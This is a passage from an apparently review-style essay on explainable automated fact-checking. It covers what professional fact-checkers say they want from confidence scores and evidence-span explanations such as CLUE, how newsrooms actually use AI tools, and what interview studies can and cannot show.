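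The participants disagreed about whether an explanation has to be faithful to how the tool works. Three would accept an unfaithful one if it was easy to understand and pass on to readers. The US journalist worried that such a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". The first three seem to want evidence that justifies the verdict to a reader, and a program can find such evidence without access to the model.

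### Percentages and conflicting evidence

The participants knew confidence scores mainly from detectors of AI-generated media, which report results such as "99.9%". An Indian fact-checker found the scores reassuring when he was only half sure himself. Several others did not know how to read them, and one asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" The scores in *Show me the evidence* would not have helped him. If they are rescaled entropy over two labels, 65% and 74% correspond to verdict probabilities of about 0.93 and 0.96, which readers could not guess from the scores.

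A Polish fact-checker said that a score of 70% with no explanation would make him more sceptical. He wanted the tool to continue with "because" and a reason, such as that a report came from a scientist who had often had papers retracted. Warren and colleagues conclude that confidence does not measure the quality of the evidence. When a score didn't match their own impression, several participants ran the same file through other tools. This may expose an error, but the scores are comparable only if each tool is well calibrated.

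Fact-checkers in Warren and colleagues' study compare sources by looking at the method, the period covered, and any published criticism. The study does not report how they would want a tool to present contradictory passages. In an earlier study, *True or False* (Micallef, Armacost and colleagues, 2022), a Slovenian fact-checker deliberately consulted experts with different views to find out where they agreed and disagreed. People who work this way will often already know about a conflict. They need help deciding which side deserves more weight, which a "disagree" label does not provide.

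### How the work differs from the experiments

Micallef and colleagues interviewed 21 fact-checkers from 19 countries and identified five steps in their work: choosing a claim, putting it in context, consulting data and experts, writing the report, and distributing it. A participant from Kazakhstan illustrated these steps with the claim that a Canadian think tank had ranked Hong Kong's police the sixth most reliable in the world. Before he had a claim and an evidence passage to give to a verification model, he would need to find out whether the think tank existed and was really a think tank, then look for the study and check how many countries it covered and what criteria it used.

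A colleague in Kyrgyzstan said that the simplest checks take an hour, most take two to three days, and a hard one can take a month or more. Colleagues and editors reviewed most participants' reports repeatedly before publication, and the rating was usually settled during that review.

Highlighting key spans in two short passages saves very little of this time. In HealthVer, the two passages together average 76 words, which most people can read in under half a minute. Spans would save more time in a long government report or court file. However, every attribution method that Sun, Atanasova and colleagues compared in their known-answer tests got worse with longer passages, so the methods are weakest on the long documents where they would help fact-checkers most.

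Fourteen of the 21 participants were sceptical about automating fact-checking with AI. But most were open to AI tools that showed how they checked a claim, which sources they used, and the reasons for their rating.

Researchers often have a different use in mind. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (2023) classifies the purposes stated in 100 research papers. In 22%, the system was meant to replace the whole process, without human involvement. Another 18% aimed to help journalists check public claims, and 4% to help them check articles before publication. According to Warren and colleagues' summary of the same study, only 31% of the papers that aimed to automate fact-checking included a method for finding evidence. CLUE also starts from evidence that someone else has found.

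### Tools in newsrooms

More recent interviews show that fact-checkers use AI widely, but mostly for other tasks. In 20 interviews with fact-checking organisations in France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece in mid-2024, Cuartielles (2026) found that they used AI mainly to monitor media, gather material and detect claims. For example, the British organisation Full Fact has a system that processes over 300,000 English sentences a day and ranks claims by "checkworthiness", according to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI*. A high score means that a claim deserves a journalist's attention, not that the system is certain the claim is true or false.

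Solopova (2025), in *From Trust to Truth*, interviewed fact-checkers in Germany and Ukraine, who relied mostly on reverse image search and tools for examining photos and videos. Most of their teams had also looked into using ChatGPT to summarise long reports or find the relevant place in a document. Finding the relevant place is the use closest to showing evidence spans, but the research team at a Berlin broadcaster found that GPT-based tools often made up page numbers. A tool could avoid that by displaying only text it had matched word for word in the document.

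Research projects have rarely led to tools that fact-checkers use every day. The broadcaster Deutsche Welle had spent at least three years on a deepfake detection project and was still not satisfied with the result. A Ukrainian team repeatedly tried to define a task based on its own propaganda database but could not find one it was willing to delegate. Ukrainian fact-checkers also said that AI handled easy cases well but failed on the hard ones, where they needed help.

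For *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professionals from 28 organisations. Some organisations had built their own systems or public chatbots for fact-checking, but the participants treated language models as assistants and kept people in charge. They reported trouble with invented content, tracing sources, and uncertainty caused by the models' probabilistic outputs. The last complaint may mean that the same question gets different answers on different runs, which explaining the entropy of a single run would not fix. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), by the same researchers and drawing on the same project, reports a similar view, that AI programs that draft notes on social media posts can support professional fact-checking but not replace it.

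Fact-checkers in Albania told Mansi, Guci and colleagues (2025) that AI output often needs further verification and sometimes adds to their workload.

None of these accounts reports results from routine use of a tool that shows evidence spans or certainty in a verdict on a text claim. Warren and colleagues do cite a trial of a tool that retrieved evidence and predicted verdicts. Professional journalists judged 59% of its verdicts accurate and 58% of its evidence sentences relevant. With that much irrelevant evidence, even a perfectly faithful explanation would often direct journalists to irrelevant sentences.

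### What spans leave out

A CLUE explanation can show that the infection rates and the 51-country comparison support different conclusions. It does not say who carried out either study, whether anyone has criticised the methods, or what further evidence would help. Even the lay participants in the decision experiment wanted the sources to be named.

*Attacks by Content* (2025) describes best practice for human experts as presenting evidence of a source's reliability and explaining possible disagreements. Automated fact-checking has traditionally omitted this step. Early classifiers rated sources mainly by surface features of their text. A method from 2024 instead collects outside evidence about a source's credibility and gives it to the model.

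Adding a warning about the source to the explanation would not be enough. Suppose a verifier receives the two vitamin D passages without the researchers' names. Its entropy can't depend on the researchers' reputations, so a faithful explanation of its certainty can't mention those reputations. The Polish fact-checker's ideal answer, that the model is only 70% sure because the scientist has had papers retracted, would then give a false reason for the 70%, even though the retractions are useful to know about when judging the evidence.

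Developers could include the source's name and record in each passage so that CLUE's search could find them as spans. They would still need to test whether the model uses this information, for example by replacing the scientist whose work was retracted with a respected one and recomputing the entropy. If the entropy barely changed, the interface could show the source's record separately, as information for the fact-checker rather than as a reason for the model's certainty.

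**Missing evidence.** When fact-checkers can't find the information they need, they often ask officials or academics. To help with this, a tool would have to identify what is missing. For example, neither vitamin D passage describes an experiment in which some people took vitamin D and others did not, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the word "lowers" in the claim. A fact-checker could act on that observation, but CLUE can only quote phrases from the input. Some participants also publish a finding that a claim is unverifiable because, as one said, "the lack of information is also information".

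Fact-checkers want readers to be able to repeat every step of a check, including the search terms and databases used. A few avoid paid tools for this reason, and CLUE's usual version would not meet their standard because it depends on GPT-4o for its relation labels. The version that runs entirely on one open model comes closer, though few readers have the hardware for it. Anyone can compare a quotation with the original document, but neither version of CLUE records how someone found that document or which others they rejected.

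### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews are good for discovering requirements that researchers had not thought of, such as avoiding paid tools so that readers can repeat a check. They are much less suited to measuring how common a requirement is. Warren and colleagues found no new themes after eight interviews, but if one in ten fact-checkers had a particular need, a random sample of eight would include none of them 43% of the time. The researchers also added questions about confidence scores after noticing that participants were sensitive to them. Eight of the ten participants discussed explaining uncertainty, but this therefore does not mean that 80% of fact-checkers would have raised it themselves.

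The participants were also imagining tools they had never used, and people can misjudge both how they would use such a tool and how they already behave. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, lay people claimed to have read the linked sources far more often than they opened them. Professionals are probably more careful, but an interview can't confirm that they would open every source under a deadline.

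The explanations fact-checkers asked for might not improve their judgement either. *Beyond Transparency* reports a study of 406 crowdworkers and journalists in which explanations made an AI system seem clearer and more useful but did not consistently improve performance. Warren and colleagues cite another experiment in which written explanations helped lay people identify false information but did not help journalists. The journalists may already have been making the checks that the explanations prompted in lay people. Effects found in lay people, good or bad, may therefore not appear in professionals.

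A direct test would give professional fact-checkers real claims with full sources, randomly vary the explanation, and record their verdicts, the time they took and the evidence they missed. Finding enough participants would be difficult. Micallef and colleagues recruited 12 people by sending around 400 emails. A study would need about 460 people to confirm the difference in overreliance that lay participants showed between certainty and verdict explanations, and in May 2024 there were only 439 independent fact-checking projects in the world. Having each fact-checker work on some claims with certainty explanations and others without them would reduce the number needed, because the study could then compare the same person's decisions under both conditions.
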